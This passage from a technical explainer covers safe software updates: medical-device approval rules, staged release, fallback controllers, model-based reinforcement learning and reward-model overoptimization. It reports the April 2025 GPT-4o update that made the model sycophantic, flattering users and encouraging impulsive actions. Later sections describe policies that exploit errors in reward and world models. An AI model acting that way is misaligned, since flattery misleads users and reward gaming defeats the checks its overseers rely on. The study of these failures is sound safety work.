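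Bad approvals also add up. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, 100 unacceptable updates lead to five bad approvals on average. The all-versions rule therefore has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Spread evenly, this allows a risk of a little over 1% for each proposed update. Comparing an update with many old versions does not use more of the budget, because an update must pass every test. If it is unacceptable relative to the third version, it can be approved only if it wrongly passes that test, and adding other tests cannot raise the chance of approval.

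### What the simulations found

In the first simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing updates like the two in the example, each a little worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately declined and improved. The third retrained a model on a growing set of patients. In the fourth, each proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. The table shows sensitivity in percent, averaged over 50 runs. The first two columns of figures show the final sensitivity, and the last two show the average over the whole period, which is lower when approval is slow.

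| Approval rule | Declining, final | Rising and falling, final | Growing data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Compare with latest | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Compare with all approved | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |

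When the quality of proposed updates declined, the latest-version rule approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by 7 points. The all-versions rule approved about one update, and both measures fell by 1 point. Comparing proposals only with the original version worked equally well in this case, but failed when their quality rose and then fell. The original was poor, so almost any later version could beat it, including versions much worse than the one in use.

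The latest-version rule had the highest final score in the second simulation. A tester can easily recognise a version that is clearly worse than the last, so bio-creep can occur only if each loss is small enough to pass. Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to produce such losses, so it does not show how often real manufacturers would propose versions that have them.

The all-versions rule costs time. In the third simulation, it adopted about two updates, while approving everything let through 38. Sensitivity ended near 95% either way, because small improvements that the tests could not confirm eventually added up to one that they could. Patients meanwhile used a worse version, and average sensitivity was 82.5% instead of 92.2%. Most of this gap comes from testing at all, since the latest-version rule averaged only 84.0%. With large gains, the stricter rule cost another 1.8 points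 on average. (The paper's text describes a 4-point difference in the final scores of two of the rules in that simulation, but its table shows none.)

The researchers also tried a version of the all-versions rule that regains some of its error budget whenever an update proves better than earlier ones. When gains were large, this version raised the average only from 75.3% to 75.7%.

The budget covers a limited window because, with a limit on errors over an unlimited time, the allowed risk would eventually run out and approvals would stop. At one update every five hours, 15 time points last about three days, so the same budget would permit about one bad approval every 16 days. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. Software that changes several times a day would need full reviews much more often.

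### When conditions change

The error guarantee assumes that the patients and data don't change. Feng and colleagues tested this with proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The all-versions rule approved some of them when they looked good, and final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% when the model was never updated.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method that adjusts how readily it approves updates. It runs many approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent patients. The software can also abstain, which leaves the decision to a doctor. If each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, abstaining has a fixed cost δ and ε is now the permitted margin, the method guarantees

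$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{expected loss at time }t\le\delta+\epsilon$$

over the $T$ time points, provided conditions do not change too abruptly from one to the next. With an abstention cost of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, the average loss is at most 0.25, however bad the proposed updates are. In simulations and on real data, the method abstained more when performance often dropped, and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

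The guarantee covers only an average over time, so it can still hold when one month is bad if other months are good. It also depends on someone learning the correct diagnosis for the monitored patients soon enough to use it, and on a doctor being available whenever the software abstains.

### US rules on planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers apply for approval of updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

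FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the preceding edition of December 2024, explains that the manufacturer has to set the pass criteria before making a change. The manufacturer should compare each changed version with the original device, and also assess how the changes interact and their combined effect. For automatically installed updates, officials suggest clear limits on how far the device can change.

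In one example, the plan for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy to the original can go into use without a new application. A change to the dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because it was not in the plan.

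These comparisons use the original device as the reference, which limits the total loss. As in the second simulation, this alone would not protect improvements made since then. If a device's sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, a later update could lower it back to 80% and still pass, unless the plan sets stricter criteria.

Bio-creep could also spread from one product to another. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. In its webinar, the FDA says that if the predicate has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version before those changes. A decline caused by the predicate's updates therefore cannot lower the standard for the new device. But the new device may later become a predicate itself, so small differences can still accumulate from product to product.

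The case for comparing software with all its earlier versions still rests mainly on simulations, because there is little practical experience so far. Healthcare Dive reported that by November 2024 the FDA had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI devices. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*, most AI device manufacturers in a study covering 2023 to 2025 did not have such a plan.

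### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changes can also add up within a single update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

For each major update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, combines them, and then tests the combined model. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

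A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and each of three new signals adds 1.2. The answer still loses 1.8 points with any one new signal and 0.6 with any two, but with all three it gains 0.6, so training starts to encourage flattery. An engineer who tests the signals separately sees only a small shift each time. The real cause was probably more complicated than this example, because only one of the changes OpenAI describes is clearly a new reward signal. OpenAI has not published a test that removes the changes one at a time.

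Testing the combined changes isn't always enough to catch a problem. OpenAI's combined model did well on stored test problems, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

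A limit on total change would not have prevented the release if OpenAI had used the same measurements. Comparing the new model with every earlier version would have shown the same high ratings and test scores. User ratings were also a poor independent check, because the new reward was based on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to get more of them whether or not its answers are better.

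Changes that are harmless on their own still need to be tested together for harms the reward may have encouraged. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement.

### Staged release and rollback

Staged release limits the harm from an update of any size by giving it to a few users first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, releasing it to 1% of them for a week would harm about 50 people, while a full release would harm 5,000. Fifty cases may be enough to reveal the fault if someone is looking for it.

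In the GPT-4o case, the small live test did not measure the relevant harm. The full rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, so OpenAI did most of its monitoring after everyone had the new version. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while OpenAI worked out what was wrong.

Some harms do not appear in a small group. If 1% of drivers receive a new traffic forecast, they are too few to change the traffic, so the test doesn't show what happens when everyone follows the forecast. Staged release also doesn't prevent small losses from adding up over many updates (bio-creep) if each stage compares the new version only with the current one. An operator can measure the total change by keeping a small group on an old trusted version. Staged release does not reverse harm to the first users.

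Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, limits how long a bad update stays in service. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the new GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

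The episode lasted about five days from the first release to the end of the rollback, enough time for 24 updates on a five-hour cycle. If one of them caused a sudden fault, the operator could return to the version before it. But if 100 updates each did a little harm, no single update would account for the loss, and returning to the trusted version from three weeks earlier would discard every improvement since. That version may no longer suit current conditions. The operator also has to remove records produced by the bad versions from the training data, or the next update may repeat their mistakes.

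Rollback restores the software, but it cannot undo what a user has already done on the software's advice, recover files that an agent deleted without a backup, or repair a damaged chiller.

### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller acts faster than a rollback because it takes over as soon as the system enters a dangerous state. Mao and colleagues used one in the load balancer described earlier, where it took over from the learned policy whenever a queue reached 100 requests.

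The fallback made large changes in behaviour possible. If it took over repeatedly after a long period of not being needed, the training program was designed to assume that conditions had changed and make the policy's choices more random, so that it would explore. Without a fallback, such random choices overloaded the servers within the first 1% of the run. With the fallback, the learned policy eventually cut response times by 9.8% under one workload and 11.5% under another, compared with the best fixed rule for each. These results come from a small simulation, but they show that a policy can make bad choices during learning without wrecking the system.

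Mao and colleagues also prove that if the best policy never enters a dangerous state, it remains the best policy after a large enough penalty is added for entering one. If the best policy would sometimes let a queue grow past 100, the fallback rules that policy out, and the operator gives up some performance for safety.

The fallback works only while the total load is below the servers' capacity, and it doesn't prevent losses while the queue stays below the threshold. If a series of updates lengthened the typical queue from 20 requests to 90, users would wait much longer, but the fallback would never take over. A different trigger, suggested by Mao and colleagues, could help. An operator could keep running a fixed rule on part of the traffic and intervene when the learned policy does much worse than the rule. This would limit the total loss, because the policy would always be compared with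 the same rule.

A chatbot has no obvious sign, like a long queue, that it is time to switch to a safer model. Each sycophantic answer may look acceptable by itself, and the harm may build up over weeks of conversation. Switching would also not undo the earlier conversations.

When damage would be permanent, the fallback has to take over before it happens. In their proof, Mao and colleagues define *doomed states*, from which no choice of actions can rule out reaching a dangerous state later. For example, a chiller may still be at a normal temperature when it is too late to prevent overheating. A threshold on the current temperature would not detect this, so the operator also needs a forecast of where each action will lead.

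## Larger updates supported by a model of the system

An engineer can train a policy in simulation if she has a model that predicts where each action will lead. To build the model, she records data from the policy in service and trains a network to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and the action. She then runs simulated episodes, using the model in place of the live system, and updates the policy with thousands of gradient steps before putting only the final version into service. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning and often call the network a world model.

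A good model can provide information that is missing from the old data. In the earlier chiller example, the building was short of cooling 1% of the time under the old policy and 10% of the time under the new one. An accurate model would have shown the extra shortages in simulation. But the model has to be accurate in situations that the old policy seldom reached, which have the fewest records.

### Adding model error to policy change

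Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bounded how far a policy's true return $J(\pi)$ can fall below the return $\hat J(\pi)$ that the model predicts:

$$J(\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi)-\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\right)$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the total variation distance between the real and predicted outcomes, averaged over the situations the old policy encounters, at the time step where this average is largest. The policy change $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any situation. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same bound to support the method described below.

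With a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the possible shortfall is $180\,\epsilon_m+400\,\epsilon_\pi$, where $\epsilon_m$ is the model error and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy change. If both are 0.01, the shortfall could be 5.8 on a return scale of 10. Cutting the model error to 0.002 lowers this by 1.44, so the policy change can increase by 0.0036 without raising the original bound. A model five times as accurate therefore allows an update only 36% larger, and a model with no measured error allows one 45% larger.

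The exchange rate is this poor because the proof compares the new policy's true return with the old policy's true return, and then compares the old policy's true return with the new policy's predicted return. Each comparison adds $200\,\epsilon_\pi$ to the shortfall, although the first and last returns belong to the same policy.

As a result, the bound can never guarantee an improvement. By the second comparison, the predicted return is at most $180\,\epsilon_m+200\,\epsilon_\pi$ above the old policy's true return, and the penalty exceeds that maximum by $200\,\epsilon_\pi$. For a policy change of 0.01, the bound can at best guarantee that the return will fall by no more than 2. Janner and colleagues call the analysis "overly pessimistic".

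A model that is accurate in every situation, whatever the action, justifies much larger updates. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider running the same policy in the real system and in the model. If the predicted outcomes are never more than a total variation distance $e$ from the real ones, and the model's rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, the two returns differ by at most

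$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

As in the earlier argument about two policies that share their random choices, the real and simulated episodes still match after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^t$. For $e=0.01$ and a discount of 0.9, a policy's real and simulated values differ by at most 0.83 on the scale of 10. This bound does not depend on how much the policy changes, so an engineer could switch straight to the policy that is best in the model and lose at most twice 0.83, or about 1.7, compared with the best policy in reality.

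With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the same model error allows a difference of 50 on a scale of 100. Records from the old policy also cannot establish that a model is accurate everywhere, because they contain little data on actions the old policy avoided.

### Short simulated episodes

Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly a model's accuracy declines. They trained models on one policy's data, went on improving the policy, and tested the models on each intermediate version. The error grew as the policy moved further from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

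They also shortened the simulations. Each simulated episode starts from a recorded real situation and lasts only $k$ steps, so model errors have little time to build up. Let $\epsilon'$ be the model's error under the new policy. At a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, their bound on the shortfall becomes

$$200\times0.9^k\,\epsilon_\pi+20\,k\,\epsilon'$$

Longer simulations reduce the first term, which comes from starting in the old policy's situations, and increase the second. With a policy change of 0.01 and a model error of 0.002, the best length is 16 steps, which reduces the possible shortfall from 2.0 with no simulation to 1.0. The first simulated step takes $20\,\epsilon_\pi$ off the possible shortfall and adds $20\,\epsilon'$, so by this bound the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the policy change. When Janner and colleagues assumed the worst about the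 model's accuracy under a new policy, the best length was zero.

Their algorithm, MBPO, took 20 to 40 gradient steps for every recorded step. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 recorded steps as soft actor-critic (SAC) did after 3 million. SAC is a widely used method that learns from stored data without a model of the system. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, gradually lengthening the simulations from one step to 15 worked best, though single-step simulations kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

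MBPO changes the policy after every recorded step, so it needs less data. However, an operator who had to test each new policy before using it could not run MBPO.

### Five to ten deployments

Matsushima and colleagues proposed counting deployments as well as data. An algorithm's *deployment efficiency* depends on how many different policies it uses to collect data before it learns the task. If it collects $B$ records in each of $I$ deployments, it uses $I\times B$ records but only $I$ deployments. SAC normally changes its policy after every record, so it makes 100,000 to a million deployments on standard tests.

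Their own method, BREMEN, repeats this cycle:

1. Collect a large batch of records with the policy in service.
2. Train five networks on all the records so far, each to predict the next situation from the present one and the action.
3. Train a new policy network to imitate the deployed policy, using only the latest batch. Further training starts from this copy.
4. Run simulated episodes, picking one of the five models at random to predict each step, and improve the policy by thousands of trust-region steps, each with a limit on KL divergence.
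5. Deploy the result.

Using several models makes it harder for the policy to exploit an error in only one of them. Starting from the copy keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the models' training data. In tests, this kept the policy closer to the deployed one than an explicit penalty on divergence did.

The tests used four simulated robots, with five deployments each for Ant and HalfCheetah and ten each for Hopper and Walker2d. Each deployment collected 100,000 or 200,000 records. BREMEN learned successful policies for all four robots, while the other methods often made hardly any progress with so few deployments. Ordinary SAC needed substantially fewer records and its final policies were sometimes better, but it made 100,000 to 500,000 deployments.

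BREMEN therefore suits systems where data are plentiful but policies can't be deployed often. Learning to control Ant took a million records, collected in batches of 200,000. At 300 records a day, the cooling plant would need about nine years to collect that many.

Matsushima and colleagues also tested a single large update using fixed data from a partly trained SAC policy. The table shows the average total reward over five runs. ME-TRPO, an earlier method, also uses several models and trust-region steps but does not start from a copy of the old policy.

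| Robot | Old policy | ME-TRPO, 1 million records | BREMEN, 1 million records | BREMEN, 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,191 | 1,258 | 3,328 | 1,347 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,126 | 1,804 | 8,055 | 5,823 |
| Hopper | 1,128 | 518 | 2,058 | 1,632 |
| Walker2d | 1,376 | 211 | 2,346 | 2,280 |

On three of the four robots, training inside the models without the copy produced a policy much worse than the old one that supplied the data. BREMEN's average score was higher than the old policy's in every case, but results varied between runs. On Hopper with 50,000 records, the standard deviation was 796, so some runs probably ended below the old policy's score.

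The copy is less useful when the old policy is bad. From a million records of random actions, BREMEN scored only 270 on Hopper and 254 on Walker2d, and ME-TRPO did better on three of the four robots. A single update can't get far from a policy that has never kept the robot upright, so BREMEN needs several deployments to learn from scratch.

Theory gives little assurance about the size of these updates. Matsushima and colleagues prove that $T$ trust-region steps, each with a KL limit of δ, add at most $T\sqrt{\delta/2}$ to the total variation distance between the old and new policies. With their settings for Ant, 2,000 steps and a limit of 0.05, this bound is 316. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from the seventh step on. BREMEN's simulated episodes were also 250 to 1,000 steps long, far longer than Janner and colleagues found useful. The large batches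 and the starting copy may explain why training still worked.

Making fewer deployments makes careful testing practical, because each gain is larger and easier to detect, though any single deployment may still be unsafe. By the earlier sample-size rule, testing every update takes a million times fewer observations in total if an improvement is split into five equal updates instead of 500.

### How few deployments can be enough

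Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, asked how few deployments reinforcement learning can use. They studied tasks of $H$ steps in which the rewards and the probability of each outcome are linear functions of $d$ known features. Each deployment may collect a large batch of episodes, but all batches must have the same size $N$, fixed in advance, and $N$ may not grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

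If every deployed policy is deterministic, the hardest tasks need on the order of $dH$ deployments. If policies may choose actions at random, they need on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The number depends on $H$ because a policy can't collect data about late stages of a task until it handles the early ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, patients leave a multi-stage medical treatment if the first stage doesn't help, so the doctors learn nothing about the second. Random exploration reaches only a few steps past the known part of the task, since the number of possible paths multiplies at each step.

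The cooling plant makes 288 decisions a day. With 50 features and 10,000 episodes per deployment, the logarithm rounds up to 4, so the formula gives 72 deployments, up to a constant factor. This figure applies to the hardest tasks of that size, with no prior knowledge. BREMEN's five deployments are consistent with this, because a task can be much easier if its starting situations are varied or if all situations are reachable within a few steps. A plant with sensible hand-written rules also starts with data from the whole day.

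Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give a method that needs only $H$ deployments, close to the lower limit. Its data requirement is less practical, growing as $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted gap to the best return. For the plant with 50 features and a permitted gap of 10% of the return scale, the method would need about six trillion days of records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

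These results cover only the number of deployments and the amount of data, not the return lost while learning. Regret is the total return lost compared with using the best policy from the start. The best learners keep regret roughly proportional to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but Qiao and Wang point out that no such learner can be deployment-efficient under the definition above. The first policy is chosen without any data on the task, so it may lose return at every step. Its deployment can therefore last only about $\sqrt T$ steps if regret is to stay near $\sqrt T$. Since all deployments must be equally long, there must be about $\sqrt T$ of them, or 1,000 for a million steps.

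Most of this conflict comes from requiring all deployments to be the same length. If the operator can start with short deployments and lengthen them as the policy improves, much as lazy deploy does, the lower limits on the number of policy changes and batches grow far more slowly with $T$. Qiao and Wang's lower limit on policy changes is on the order of $dH\log\log T$, and $\log\log T$ is only 2.6 for a million steps and 3.0 for a billion. They leave open whether any method can reach these limits. Short first deployments make sense in a live system anyway, since the early policies are the most likely to be bad.

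### Google's data-centre cooling

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes one very large update to a real system. A large Google data centre had dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan, a water valve and its own hand-tuned controller. The team replaced these controllers with a single one that planned for all the units together.

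To collect data for a model, the team had the software change every fan and valve at random for about three hours. Each setting had to stay within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and it could change by at most a fixed amount every 30 seconds. The team then fitted a linear model of temperatures and air pressures to the data. They used the building's layout to simplify the model, so that each sensor's reading depended only on nearby equipment.

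The controller then used the model to plan ahead, carried out only the first action, and planned again 30 seconds later. This is called model-predictive control. A wrong prediction affects one action before new sensor readings correct the plan. The limits on range and rate of change always apply.

Lazic and colleagues compared three models by running the controller for about a day with each. The first model was trained on the three hours of random exploration, the second on a week of records from the old controllers, and the third on three hours of records from a learning controller that always took the action it thought best. When temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, the average costs were 110, 118 and 140. Random exploration led to the lowest cost with one fifty-sixth as much data as the week of old records. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that a model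 could learn little from their records about the effect of each setting, the same problem that Luo and colleagues met at the cooling plant.

The team then compared one day of the new controller with a week of the old ones, using the same temperature targets. The score combines fan and water use, and lower is better.

| Entering water | Server load | Old controllers | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
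| 20.5 °C or cooler | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Warmer | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5 °C or cooler | Over 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Warmer | Over 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The new controller did best at high load and did worse than the old ones when the load was low and the water was cool. The score overstates the savings because it rises with the square of each setting. Running the new controller cost 94% as much as running the old ones. A version that controlled the air temperature at the servers directly cost 90.7% as much, and the team estimated a possible saving of about 9%. Both comparisons used only the periods when conditions were near their targets, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer tests.

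The old and new controllers would almost never have picked exactly the same settings, so the total variation distance between them was close to 1, too large for any of the bounds on policy updates to justify the change. The change was safe because the settings were limited, the controller replanned often, and conditions stayed within the narrow range where a linear model was good enough. A few hours of exploration can't cover a heatwave or a broken pump, and the team noted that rare conditions might require more exploration later.

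The planner also treated server load and water temperature as constant. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes combining reinforcement learning with forecasts of load or temperature, so the cooling changes before conditions drift out of range.

Google introduced another cooling system more gradually. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google and DeepMind built software in 2016 that recommended settings, and began letting it control the cooling directly two years later. Starting with recommendations lets engineers compare a model's predictions with the results before they rely on it.

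### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

The main objection to training a policy inside a model is that the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. *RENEW* (2026) calls this *model exploitation*, where the policy finds outcomes that the model predicts wrongly and earns high simulated returns that it can't repeat in the real system. The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists this as a central concern.

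Suppose the model for chilled water has data only from 5 to 8 °C, where each degree warmer saves 30 kilowatt-hours a day. If the model assumes the same saving at higher temperatures, the best policy in simulation sets the water to 15 °C, and the building becomes damp. Random errors can also make a policy look better than it is. If 1,000 policies are equally good and the model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours, the best-looking policy will seem about 32 kilowatt-hours better than it is. This overestimate grows as the training tries more policies.

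*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks at least two policies in the opposite order to their real performance. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies unless the model ranks every policy correctly or rates them all the same. Limiting the choice to a short list of policies does not always prevent it.

The proof uses the slopes of the true and predicted returns. For example, a policy with two parameters might have a true slope of (1, 0) and a predicted slope of (0.8, 0.6). Changing the parameters by a small multiple t of (−0.5, 0.8) then raises the predicted return by about 0.08t and lowers the true return by about 0.5t. Some move of this kind exists unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction.

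The theorem doesn't imply that training will make such a move, or that the move would do much harm. In this example, a gradient step follows the predicted slope, (0.8, 0.6), which also raises the true return. The danger grows after many steps, once the policy has made the improvements that raise both the predicted and the true return. This may be why a few simulated steps often help while thousands can ruin a policy.

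The paper therefore also considers only reversals larger than a chosen amount, and uses Lobel and Parr's result to derive a horizon within which a model can't cause them. The largest possible reversal is twice the difference in returns. Based on the earlier figures, if the model's outcomes are never more than 0.01 from the real ones, this is about 8% of the return scale over an effective horizon of five decisions, 17% over ten, and more than 99% over a hundred.

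This supports keeping simulations short, as do some experiments. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and real returns matched closely on the Hopper task, and that the model tended to underestimate the real return across their tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between prediction and reality when swinging a jointed pendulum upright, and attributes this to the short horizon and replanning at every step. Each close match comes from a single task with an accurate model, so these results are modest evidence about an industrial plant or a service with many users.

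Other methods limit where the policy can go. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several that train without collecting new data. MOReL discourages the policy from entering situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends each simulated episode before the predictions become too uncertain, and proves that the policy will improve within the remaining region if the simulated gain exceeds the possible error.

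All of these depend on the model's uncertainty being a good guide to its errors. Engineers often estimate that uncertainty from the disagreement between several models. But models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and their disagreement is then small even though they are wrong. If no records come from water above 8 °C, all five of BREMEN's networks might extend the same straight line to 15 °C.

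Avoiding uncertain situations also has a drawback, because the best policy may lie in one of them. The method in *Beyond Conservatism* deploys a cautious policy but improves the model through separate interaction with the system. Each BREMEN deployment similarly helps correct the model, because a policy that exploits one of the model's mistakes produces records of what really happens. On a live system, exploiting such a mistake can harm users or machinery, so an operator would want hard limits on the actions and a small first release before relying on a large update from a model.

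## Larger updates supported by a better reward model

To simulate a cooling plant, an engineer has to predict how the building will respond. A chat assistant is easier to simulate, because adding a word just makes the reply one word longer. The reward is harder to get, because only people can judge how good a finished reply is, and they can't rate millions of them. Engineers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of ratings and use its scores instead.

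Raters usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply $y$ a score $\hat r(y)$, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat r(y_2)-\hat r(y_1)}}$$

With equal scores the probability is 50%, and a lead of one point raises it to 73%.

With a reward model, a small enough step is guaranteed to raise only the score, and people may still like the new replies less.

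### Errors far from the training data

Raters compare replies from an existing policy, so the reward model is most accurate on replies like those. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer replies well past the point where people stop preferring them (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

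Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and both people and the reward model give ordinary replies 0.6. The reward model gives very long replies 0.9, but people would give them 0.4. If an update makes a tenth of the replies very long, the predicted reward rises by 0.03 and the true reward falls by 0.02. Limiting the size of the update limits the damage, since changing a tenth of the replies can lower the true reward by at most 0.1. But to guarantee a gain, the engineer would need to know how accurate the reward model is on very long replies, and she has no human ratings of them.

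### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before this happens. They needed the true reward for more replies than human raters could score, so they used a stand-in for the raters.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. Its score counted as the true reward.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always preferred the one it scored higher.
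3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, generates $n$ replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. They recorded the true reward as the replies moved away from those of the initial policy.

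The policy's distance from the initial policy was measured throughout as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, with the KL divergence computed over whole replies. In PPO training, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 when choosing among 1,000 replies.

The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. Researchers call this *reward overoptimization*. Two formulas fitted the true reward well:

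$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at

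$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

where the true reward is $\beta d$. It returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because the paper shows its fitted constants only in graphs. Let α be 0.6 for both reward models, and let β be 0.2 for one and 0.18 for the other, which is slightly better. The table gives the true reward after reinforcement learning, in standard deviations of the initial policy's true reward.

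| Distance *d* | KL divergence | True reward, β = 0.2 | True reward, β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) | 1.77 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 1.37 | 1.86 (peak) |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 1.21 |

Lowering β by a tenth nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the best true reward by about a quarter. This is the case for improving the reward model instead of taking smaller steps. Step size doesn't appear in the formula, so smaller steps towards the same reward model should reach the same peak more slowly.

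Limits on individual updates offer little protection here. In a reply of 500 tokens, a KL divergence of 55 averages 0.11 per token. A single update that reached DPPO's limit of 0.05 at every token would cover two-thirds of the distance to the peak. Gao and colleagues also added a penalty for KL divergence to the reward, which stopped the policy sooner but did not measurably improve the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

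### Noise and systematic errors

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of any predicted gain that is real is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\text{Var}(\text{true reward})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every predicted gain is real, so the true reward still rises with the score, though by less than the engineer expected. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the data, as in the example of length. Gao and colleagues think such errors account for most of β.

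One of the paper's examples shows best-of-n replies to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge", with a predicted score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a predicted score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a true score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The stand-in for human judgement, which gave the true scores, therefore made mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure the harm from exploiting them.

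### What moves the peak

With reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so the peak came at a higher KL divergence. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

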